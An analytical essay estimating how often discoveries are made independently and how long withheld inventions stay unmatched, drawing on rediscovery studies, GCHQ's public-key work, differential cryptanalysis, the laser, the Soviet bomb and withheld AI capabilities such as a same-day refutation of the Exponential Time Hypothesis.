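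Hagstrom also asked about current work, and 1.2% of the scientists said that someone had already anticipated it. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5%. Both figures depend on the scientists' own judgement of what counted as the same result, and on whether they had heard about the rival.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had much better records. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished structure in a shared databank before publication. The deposits usually stay confidential until publication, so a team that finishes second still leaves a dated record. For 1999 to 2017, they found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. This is the most trustworthy figure of the group because the databank covers nearly everything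 in the field, including proteins solved by only one team. It may be slightly low, since a team that gave up before finishing would have deposited nothing.

Deryc Painter and colleagues used new technical words in evolutionary medicine as a sign of new ideas. Between 2007 and 2011, papers introduced 3,488 words that appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these words, or 5.6%, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because one author may have written several of the papers that introduced the same word. Two papers can also borrow a word from another field without making the same discovery.

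Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later scientists repeatedly cited side by side in one bracket, which probably means they regarded the two as the same discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers, or one pair for every 2,700 papers. But a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three papers citing them together were available in full. If more than about one paper in 80 could have qualified, the rate among those papers is below 3%, though nobody seems to know how many could.

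Patents give by far the lowest figure. Until 2013, the US patent office awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by 6.3 million patents and gets 0.02%. The 6.3 million looks more like the number of applications than the number of patents granted, but halving it would raise the rate only to 0.04%.

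The numerator is more likely to be the problem. Inventors search earlier patents and abandon inventions they find there, and rivals may settle or give up before a formal proceeding begins. So 0.02% measures how often two applicants fought to a decision over the same invention, which must be rarer than two people inventing the same thing.

Kelly cites a study by Adam Jaffe of cases that did lead to a dispute. In 45% of them, both sides could show a working model within six months of each other, and in 70%, within a year. Kelly presents this as evidence that near-simultaneous invention is a regular part of innovation. But a dispute is likely only when two people invent something at about the same time, so the gaps were bound to be short.

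Clancy also makes a rough estimate from rejected applications. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many of these rejections concern only part of an application, and the applicant can narrow the claim. He estimates that at most 57% were serious enough to defeat the whole application, which gives 8% of patents reinvented over a decade, or 0.8% a year. This figure could be too high, because some of the later applicants may have adapted a patent they had read, or too low, because other people who could have reinvented something found the patent and never applied.

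Estimates from samples of famous inventions vary widely. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter searched for other inventors of about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, all dated between 1800 and 1970. He found at least a second workable description or serious attempt for 105 of them (55%), and two or more successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Potter's share is much lower, even with failed attempts included.

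Potter used a fairly loose standard for independence. He excluded obvious copying, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber, which Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But he usually trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he did not exclude an inventor merely for having heard of another's attempt. By that standard, the Soviet maser of 1955 could well count as a second success, although its builders had read Columbia's letter.

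Potter's figures are much higher than Hill and Stein's partly because he allowed much more time. For example, he counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor as a second description of the device that Bell Laboratories tried to patent in 1948. A structural biologist, by contrast, can usually match a rival's work on a protein only in the short period before the rival publishes. If Potter's second successes typically had ten years to appear, 38% corresponds to an annual chance of about 5%. That is still higher than in structural biology, probably because he looked only at important inventions.

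### How long would a missed discovery stay missed?

These studies mostly measure the chance that someone else gets there while a scientist is still working. Clancy converts it into an annual chance of rediscovery. Suppose that a project takes a year and that the scientist has a 2–3% chance of losing the race. If the scientist drops the idea and the chance stays the same, the probability that nobody publishes it in the first year is 97–98%. Over twenty years it is that number multiplied by itself twenty times:

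- at 3% a year, 0.97²⁰ = 54%
- at 2% a year, 0.98²⁰ = 67%

If the chance of publication is 2–3% a year, the idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished for two decades. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% covers the whole period, the probability that the idea remains unpublished rises to 74–82%. At an annual chance of 10%, it falls to 12%.

| Annual chance of rediscovery | Chance nobody succeeds in 5 years | Chance nobody succeeds in 20 years | Years until the odds of rediscovery are even |
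|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from assuming that the chance of discovery stays constant. It could rise as better tools make the discovery easier, as radar did for the maser, or fall when researchers move on to other problems and nobody is left who would think of the question.

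The chance also varies from one idea to another. If 80% of ideas have an annual chance of 0.5% and the other 20% have 12.5%, the average is 2.9%, the same as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer. Applying that average to every idea gives a 56% chance that nobody finds a given idea in twenty years. But the actual chance for an idea picked at random would be 74%, because most ideas are in the 0.5% group, while for an idea in the 12.5% group it would be only 7%.

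Several studies suggest that ideas do differ in this way. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein was likely to be, using only what scientists could know before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Many more teams worked on the promising proteins. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The extra teams cannot have caused the estimated importance, because the estimate used only information available before they started.

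Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is easier to explain in other ways. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, though a second paper on a protein may draw attention to the first. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to report that someone had anticipated them, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Patent examiners also rejected more applications because of valuable patents than because of worthless ones. Jay Walker, who ran a company that produced inventions for patenting, told Kelly that in a crowded field such as e-commerce, someone had probably already thought of all his firm's ideas for tools. He expected that few others would have thought of a complex system in an unusual field.

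Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have a lot of redundancy, while the details have little. His 10% figure for an important idea is only an illustration, but Potter's results suggest that it is roughly the right order of magnitude. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter doubts that this risk is large, because his list includes inventions whose importance people recognised late, and multiples were still common. He admits that this is weak evidence unless someone compares those inventions with the ones whose importance people recognised early.

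The maser was partly of each kind, since researchers clearly wanted shorter waves but it was not obvious that stimulated emission could help produce them. This may explain why the Moscow group took 32 months to reach the same idea. If a second group had a 10% chance of reaching it each year, the chance of success within 32 months would be 25%. With a 2.5% annual chance, it would be only 7%. The second group's speed is mild evidence for the higher rate, but this is a single case, and it is well known because a second group did succeed.

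The chance of a discovery also depends on how many people are trying to make it. Merton, who did more than anyone to promote the idea of multiple discovery, warned that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of scientists working on a problem, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Suppose that five groups each have an independent 2% chance of success every year. The chance that all five fail for twenty years is 13%. If one group abstains, the chance of no discovery rises only to 20%, but if four abstain, it rises to 67%. On these assumptions, one group abstaining alone would do little to delay the discovery, but a collective agreement could delay it considerably.

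### What happens when scientists cannot read each other's work

Wars and political divisions offer a rough test of whether discoveries are inevitable at a particular time, because they sometimes prevent scientists on one side from learning what the other side has discovered. If discoveries are inevitable, scientists on both sides should keep making the same ones.

Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. To measure how similar two papers' titles were, the three economists translated the titles into English and used a statistical method to group related words into topics. For each paper, they found the five most similar papers from its own side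 and the five most similar from the other side.

Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as they were to one another. During the war, papers from the two sides grew less similar each year. This trend stopped after journals began to circulate again, but the earlier similarity did not fully return, and scientists from former enemy countries still seldom met in person.

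The war also gave the two sides different problems to solve, so not all of this divergence came from the missing journals. Similar titles show only that scientists worked on related topics, not that they made the same discoveries. Still, two scientific communities that had been close began to diverge within about a year, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed sequence of discoveries.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran examined what happened to American mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed and Soviet mathematicians could move and publish freely. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school of probability theory in Moscow that trained Vladimir Arnold, among others. American mathematicians had done much less in the subjects these two men developed than one would expect given the size of American mathematics. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone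 in America who might help. A Soviet mathematician then told him that colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems.

Suppose Soviet mathematicians made discoveries at a steady pace for 40 years and none of the results reached the United States. If Americans had a 2.5% chance each year of rediscovering any given result, they would have missed 63% of the results by the end of that period. With a 10% chance, they would have missed 23%, most of them recent.

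Nobody has checked these shares against history. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more after the collapse, so there was plenty of Soviet work they had not known or used. But Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or in how often others cited them, which would be surprising if Americans had been missing many central results. The most important Soviet results may already have crossed the Iron Curtain in print, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests separating these explanations by taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and counting how many had an American equivalent. This is also about as close as we can get to directly measuring how soon rivals match a result they cannot see. The maser does not provide such a measurement, because Basov and Prokhorov could read American journals.

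### What one known multiple can show

The maser is poor evidence of how often discoveries are made more than once, because people chose it as an example knowing that two groups had invented it.

Suppose that either half of all major inventions are multiples or only 5% are, and that we think the two equally likely before looking at any cases. If we pick an invention at random and it turns out to be a multiple, that result was ten times as likely if half are multiples as if only 5% are. By Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, the probability that half are multiples rises from 50% to 91%.

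Now suppose we chose the maser because we were looking for a multiple. We would find a multiple in either world as long as at least one existed. Among 200 major inventions, there would be about 100 multiples in the first world and 10 in the second, and the chance of there being none in the second is less than one in 25,000. Our search is therefore as likely to produce an example like the maser in one world as in the other, and the probability stays at 50%.

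Even if we might have chosen the maser because it is famous for leading to the laser, it is only weak evidence. If there was an 80% chance that we were looking for a multiple and a 20% chance that we picked a major invention at random, the probability of ending up with a multiple is 90% in the first world and 81% in the second. The maser therefore raises our confidence in the first world from 50% to 53%. Adding more cases from Ogburn and Thomas's list would not help, since they chose all 148 for being multiples.

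## How long did deliberately withheld inventions stay unmatched?

Both maser groups published their work, so their history cannot show how long a secret lasts. To measure that, we need cases in which someone withheld an invention and left a dated record. The best cases come from cryptography, because government cryptographers write dated internal papers that they are not allowed to publish.

### Public-key cryptography

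In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces had trouble managing all these keys. He adds that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secret keys were unavoidable.

He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944 on private telephone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker for any eavesdropper. The receiver knows exactly what the noise was and can subtract it. The speaker needs no key, because the receiver helps to hide the message. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and in January 1970 he proved that in principle they could. His proof used three enormous tables, which an interceptor may also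 own:

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x.
2. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends the result, z.
3. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table, which gives back p.

An interceptor sees x and z but not k, and cannot work back from x to k if the tables are large and random enough. Cryptographers now call x a public key and k a private key. Tables that large would be impossible to build, so Ellis still needed a calculation to replace them.

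His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a method in which the recipient picks two large primes, P and Q, and sends only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18, because 2³⁵ leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 35. The recipient uses the two primes to work out the decoding powers, 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing 18³ by 5, and the only number below 35 that fits both results is 2. An interceptor would have to split N into its factors, which is easy for 35 but not for a number hundreds of digits long.

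Two months later another colleague, Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described a method that works like sending a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock, and the recipient removes the second. Williamson then thought of a simpler method, in which the two parties agree openly on numbers x and q, and each picks a secret number, a or b. They send each other xᵃ and xᵇ, keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power, so both end up with xᵃᵇ and can use it as a key. An interceptor would apparently have to work back from xᵃ to a to find the key, and nobody knew how to do that quickly for large numbers.

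Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, knew nothing of this work and were thinking about businesses rather than armies. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) pointed out that a network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users who all wanted private conversations would need about half a million keys. They proposed the general idea of a public key and gave the same xᵃᵇ exchange. They calculated that, with numbers 200 binary digits long, each step would take a user at most 400 multiplications, while breaking the system would take about 10³⁰ operations. They left open how to encrypt a message directly with a public key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a method, now known as RSA, in April 1977.

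The public inventions matched the withheld ones very closely. In RSA the recipient chooses a power and publishes it with N, whereas Cocks always used N as the power. Ellis calls this difference superficial. He describes the Stanford key exchange as identical to Williamson's, except that Diffie and Hellman required q to be prime.

Academic researchers also found things GCHQ had missed. Diffie and Hellman saw that a public key makes digital signatures possible, because anyone can use it to check a message that only the owner of the private key could have produced. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers receive keys through a chain of command and seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the most important uses did not occur to people working for the military.

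GCHQ's claim to have been first relies on papers that it kept secret itself, so it needs some corroboration. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), provides this by describing a memorandum of 15 October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth of the NSA already credits Williamson's 1974 paper and concludes that non-secret encryption is no longer secret. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention when GCHQ published its papers in December 1997.

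Ellis's idea stayed unmatched in public for six years and five months, until Diffie and Hellman presented the concept at a conference in June 1976. Cocks's method stayed unmatched for three years and four months. Williamson's key exchange is harder to date. Ellis says that Williamson thought of it long before writing it down, but his note is dated 10 August 1976, and the journal had received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript on 3 June. Going by the documents alone, the Stanford researchers may have been first, although Bomgardner dates the Stanford key exchange to August too.

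The note also gives a reason for the delay. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976), one of the method's inventors, admits to having "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove the method secure. He guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 binary digits of key. GCHQ therefore had a promising method but not a system ready to deploy.

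GCHQ also underestimated its rivals. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to put their concept into practice, but they either already had the key exchange or were within weeks of it. Once the question was clear, the open researchers also moved faster. Researchers at MIT took ten months to get from the Stanford conference paper to RSA, while GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. This is only one comparison, but a plausible explanation is that anyone could work on Diffie and Hellman's problem, while only a few cleared mathematicians could work on Ellis's.

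### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages that cash machines send to a central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained why IBM withheld them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew a powerful way of breaking codes. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided that publishing the design rules would reveal the attack and reduce the United States' lead in cryptography.

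The attack now known as differential cryptanalysis was called the T attack inside IBM. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR, which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. An attacker who tries to follow a single message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because the unknown key affects every step. But an attacker can instead follow two messages and look only at where they differ. If one message has a 1 in some position and the other has a 0, they still differ there after XOR with the same key bit, whatever that bit is, so the attacker can track the difference through the XOR without knowing the key.

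The differences then pass through lookup tables called S-boxes, each turning six bits into four. For some input differences, certain output differences are much more common than others. An attacker can therefore predict a likely pattern of differences through all the rounds, encrypt huge numbers of message pairs, and look for a pair that fits the pattern, which gives information about the key.

IBM chose the S-boxes to make these patterns rare. For any input difference, no output difference occurs in more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs, so an attacker has at most a one in four chance of predicting the output difference of one S-box. The designers also made sure that the differences pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over twelve rounds that is about 19 S-boxes, and the chance of predicting them all is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or one in about 275 billion.

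The public rediscovery began in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started to investigate the method in Israel. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without saying how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) broke an eight-round version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer. Their attack on the full sixteen rounds required the target machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

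IBM's secret lasted about 14 years before anyone outside published part of it, and 16 before the full method appeared. Both figures are minimums, since Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first knew of the attack. That is a long time, given that every researcher in the field could study DES itself and several had already worked out some of its design rules by reverse engineering. Many also suspected that IBM was hiding something, but they thought it was a deliberate weakness in DES rather than an unusual strength.

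After those 14 years, three sets of researchers found all or part of the method within about two years, which does not look like a constant annual chance of rediscovery. A likely common cause is FEAL, a cipher similar to DES but weaker. Biham and Shamir say that it motivated the first version of their attack, and den Boer and Murphy both targeted it. The method was especially hard to discover by studying DES, because IBM had designed DES to resist it, and it became much easier to find once FEAL was published. A forecaster in 1980 who extrapolated from the steady failure to break DES could not have foreseen this.

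### The laser

The laser is a poor example of a withheld invention, although people sometimes cite it as one. Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, talked twice with Townes in October 1957 about using lamps to excite atoms. Within weeks Gould had designed a laser with a mirror at each end of a tube, and on 13 November he had the notebook containing his design notarized. He hoped to keep his ideas secret until he could patent them, and left Columbia for TRG, a small defence contractor. In 1959 the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency gave TRG $999,000 to build lasers, more than three times what the company had asked for.

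The government also classified the project, and Gould could not get a security clearance, so TRG had to build his laser without him. The American Institute of Physics attributes the clearance problem to his brief participation in a Marxist study group during the war.

But Schawlow and Townes had published their own design in December 1958, and half a dozen laboratories were trying to build it. Classifying one of these projects did little to stop the others, and may have made them more open. According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, managers at Bell Laboratories worried that the Pentagon would classify all laser research, so they encouraged Ali Javan to report his work publicly while he still could.

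Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, benefited from this openness. In September 1959 he presented a paper on masers at a conference, where he learned what was holding up the groups trying to build a laser. Schawlow had dismissed pink ruby as a laser material. Maiman distrusted another physicist's measurement that only about 1% of the light ruby absorbed was useful, and his own measurements gave nearly 100%. He also realized that the laser did not have to shine continuously, so a photographic flashlamp could supply the power. On 16 May 1960, with company funding, he and his assistant Irnee D'Haenens got the first laser to work.

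Secrecy probably delayed the laser very little. TRG applied for its contract in early 1959, so even if Gould could have produced a laser the day the money arrived, it would have come less than a year and a half sooner. It is doubtful that he could have, since Hecht thinks nobody was close then because they lacked the right material. Within three weeks of Maiman's press conference in July 1960, TRG had copied his laser from press reports, even though the photographs showed a different design from the one that had first worked. The company clearly had the skill to build a laser but lacked the idea of combining ruby with a flashlamp. Nobody knows whether Gould would have thought of that. Barring him from the work may have kept TRG from being first, in which case the laser was invented in California rather than on Long Island because of secrecy.

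If Hughes had kept the laser secret, its lead would probably have lasted about seven months. Javan, William Bennett and Donald Herriott had been working on a gas laser since before Maiman's success, and they continued with it until it ran in December 1960. IBM built two lasers in late 1960, but they don't count as independent because IBM had copied Maiman's flashlamps and the shape of his ruby. Managers at Hughes expected an even shorter lead. Physics Today reports that they pressed Maiman to publish because they feared Columbia would beat them. They overestimated their rival, unlike Ellis, who had thought his rivals were further behind than they were. Columbia's group was stuck with a corrosive vapour that attacked its glass tubes.

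### Fission and the Soviet bomb

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, which makes a chain reaction and therefore a bomb possible. Physicists at Columbia found evidence of these neutrons in early 1939, and the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep the evidence out of the *Physical Review*. Edward Teller agreed, while Enrico Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. Within a day or two, the group learned that Frédéric Joliot and two colleagues in Paris had published similar findings in *Nature* on 18 March, and Fermi then saw no point in withholding the results. About a month later the chemist Paul Harteck alerted the German War Office to the latest developments in nuclear physics.

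Spencer Weart describes this attempt at restraint in *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976). The attempt failed because several groups were making the same measurements at once and all of them had to agree to it. Many scientists of the time also found secrecy abhorrent, even those who felt responsible for how others might use their discoveries.

American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, looked through recent foreign journals in 1942 while a Red Army lieutenant and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born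 in 1913") recounts that he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union resume its own research.

Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet project. The basic idea had reached the Soviet government before the war with Germany, mostly from open publications. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* cited recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that soon after the German invasion in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. The Kremlin had assumed that such a weapon was a long way off, and these reports persuaded it to take more interest in its own physicists.

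In October 1944 the head of Soviet state security assured his superior that his staff were still gathering details of uranium work abroad (Merkulov, 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*). Spies eventually obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, helped Soviet engineers build an exact copy. They tested it in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test.

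The Soviet Union spent those four years copying a bomb whose plans it had, so they don't show how long it would have needed alone. Soviet physicists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and they could read the Smyth report, the official American account of the project. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes physicists who wrote a book on nuclear fission in 1946 and insisted that any physicist could have worked out the book's contents from that report and the recent literature. A Soviet programme without spies would surely have taken longer, but we can't work out how much longer from the date of the test, because espionage influenced even the decision to begin.

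### The delays compared, and the secrets that are missing

| What someone held back | Held since | First public match | Delay | Rivals known to have succeeded | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission (Columbia) | March 1939 | March 1939 | Days | 1 | Independent discovery |
| Idea of public-key encryption (GCHQ) | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1, and Ralph Merkle in part | Independent invention |
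| Encryption with two primes (GCHQ) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1 | Independent of GCHQ, but prompted by Diffie and Hellman |
| Key exchange (GCHQ) | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976, submitted in June | Under 3 years, perhaps none | 1 | Independent invention |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | 2, and den Boer in part | Independent invention |
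| Laser (TRG) | Never had one to hold back | May 1960 | Not applicable | 1 in May 1960, others by December | Published design |
| Plutonium bomb (United States) | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 1 | Espionage and replication |

The table counts only rivals who succeeded, because nobody recorded how many cryptographers tried to break DES and failed.

Only two of the longer delays, for the idea of public-key encryption and for differential cryptanalysis, ended in a rediscovery that owed little to leaks or announcements. Two rediscoveries in a combined 22 years or so of secrecy is a rate of roughly 9% a year, close to the 10% that Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea. That seems to support the view that a rival will match a valuable secret within about a decade.

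But the true rate could be far lower, because the agencies that keep secrets usually reveal them only after somebody else has found them. Ellis describes it as customary for cryptographers to tell their history once secrecy clearly has no further benefit, and he promised to mention no technique that was not already public. Coppersmith's team disclosed that it had known about differential cryptanalysis only after Biham and Shamir had published the technique. When they asked Coppersmith whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to answer. If IBM had a better attack that nobody has found since, it is missing from the table.

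A small calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that agencies have kept 100 secrets for 30 years, and that we hear only of those that outsiders have rediscovered:

| Annual chance of rediscovery | Secrets we would know about | Average delay among those | True average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 15 years | 100 years |
| 3% | 60 | 13 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 96 | 9 years | 10 years |

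The delays we could observe would average between 9 and 15 years in all three cases, although the true averages differ by a factor of ten. With only a handful of known examples, we couldn't distinguish the three cases. The estimate of 9% a year would also fall to about 1% if GCHQ, IBM and the NSA had between them just five other secrets of similar importance, each unmatched for 30 years.

The table can also overstate delays, because it records when someone first matched a secret in public, and a rival agency that found the same thing would have kept quiet too. Soviet cryptographers could have known about differential cryptanalysis in 1980 without anyone in the West finding out. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, seems to have had this in mind when he worried in 1979 about outsiders discovering ideas that were known, "as we suppose", only to his agency. A government that withheld a capability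 to stay ahead of another government may therefore have kept its lead for much less than 16 years.

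## How soon do rivals match a withheld AI capability?

AI companies leave a clearer record than intelligence agencies, because they usually announce a capability even when they refuse to release it. Outsiders can then count the months until a rival matches it. But an announcement shows only when the capability became publicly known, and the company may have had it for some time before.

The closest parallel to the maser comes from October 2026, when unreleased models at two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on the same day. ETH was a 27-year-old conjecture in computer science.

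### Two refutations in one day

ETH concerns 3-SAT, a problem that gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Checking every setting of n switches can take 2ⁿ tries, but researchers have found faster methods. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, lists the record as of August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is around 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰.

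Written as a power of two, the old record is 2^(0.386n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the 0.386 could fall only so far, because there is some number c above zero for which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how long OpenAI's algorithm takes. Apart from a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most:

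- 2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

C is a constant, and log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, and ETH is false.

But it shrinks very slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, this formula would drop below the old record only for more than about 2⁵⁶⁰ switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the actual algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A company would have gained no practical advantage by keeping the algorithm secret. The models that found it were much more valuable, and neither company had released its model.

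According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm the same day. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, after a team spent ten days rewriting an unreadable first version. Anthropic released its own paper later, and a copy on the mathematics site Hexagon is time-stamped 10.12 that evening, California time.

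The two results are very similar, with both papers giving the same running time and both algorithms also counting how many settings work. OpenAI's result covers conditions with any fixed number of switches, while Anthropic presents its result for three. Both companies checked their work with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. OpenAI's establishes a slightly longer running time than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but this is still fast enough to refute ETH. The running time is such an odd expression that the two algorithms probably share a central idea, or at least are limited by the same obstacle.

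Anthropic calls OpenAI's result independent and concurrent, and nothing suggests that either company had seen the other's algorithm by 16 October. The announcements were probably less independent, because Anthropic's paper followed OpenAI's so closely that it looks like a response. Basov and Prokhorov similarly hurried their theory into print after reading Columbia's letter.

If the two companies had succeeded independently, each with an equal chance of doing so on any day in the same three months, the chance of both succeeding on the same day would have been about one in ninety. Their successes probably had a common cause. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, as Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). From then on, every rival knew that a model could solve famous problems and had a reason to try its own best model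 on the ones that remained. ETH was an obvious choice, since by Anthropic's count more than 800 papers assume it or a stronger hypothesis.

The example also stands out, like the maser, because it is a double discovery. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. When two companies work through long lists of famous problems, they are likely to solve some at nearly the same time. A better measure of how closely matched they were would be the share of the 372 problems OpenAI's AI solved that Anthropic's model could also have solved in early October, without seeing the answers.

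Discoveries have an even closer common cause when the researchers used the same AI model. In July 2026 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two cryptographers in the University of California system produced separate proofs for the same problem. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways. If OpenAI had withheld that model, both proofs might have been delayed or never produced. Counting them as independent would therefore exaggerate how easily the world could have done without the model.

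Independence is also harder to check now than it was for work done in 1954, when historians could find out when a journal had reached Moscow. In September 2026 OpenAI had to deny that two mathematicians' work had influenced a proof by its models. Scientific American (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the company had not used the pair's prompt or proofs, and adds that the origins of AI's mathematical ideas are hard to trace. A company can search its logs for a prompt, but it is much harder to show that none of the billions of documents in a model's training data contained a useful hint.

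### GPT-2, o1 and Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text more fluently than earlier systems. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a version with about 120 million parameters, followed by two larger versions in May and August.

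But OpenAI had published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked and how it had chosen the training text, from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, collected similar pages and adapted the code of another language model. They released a full-sized copy on 22 August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement, and estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. OpenAI released its own full version that November.

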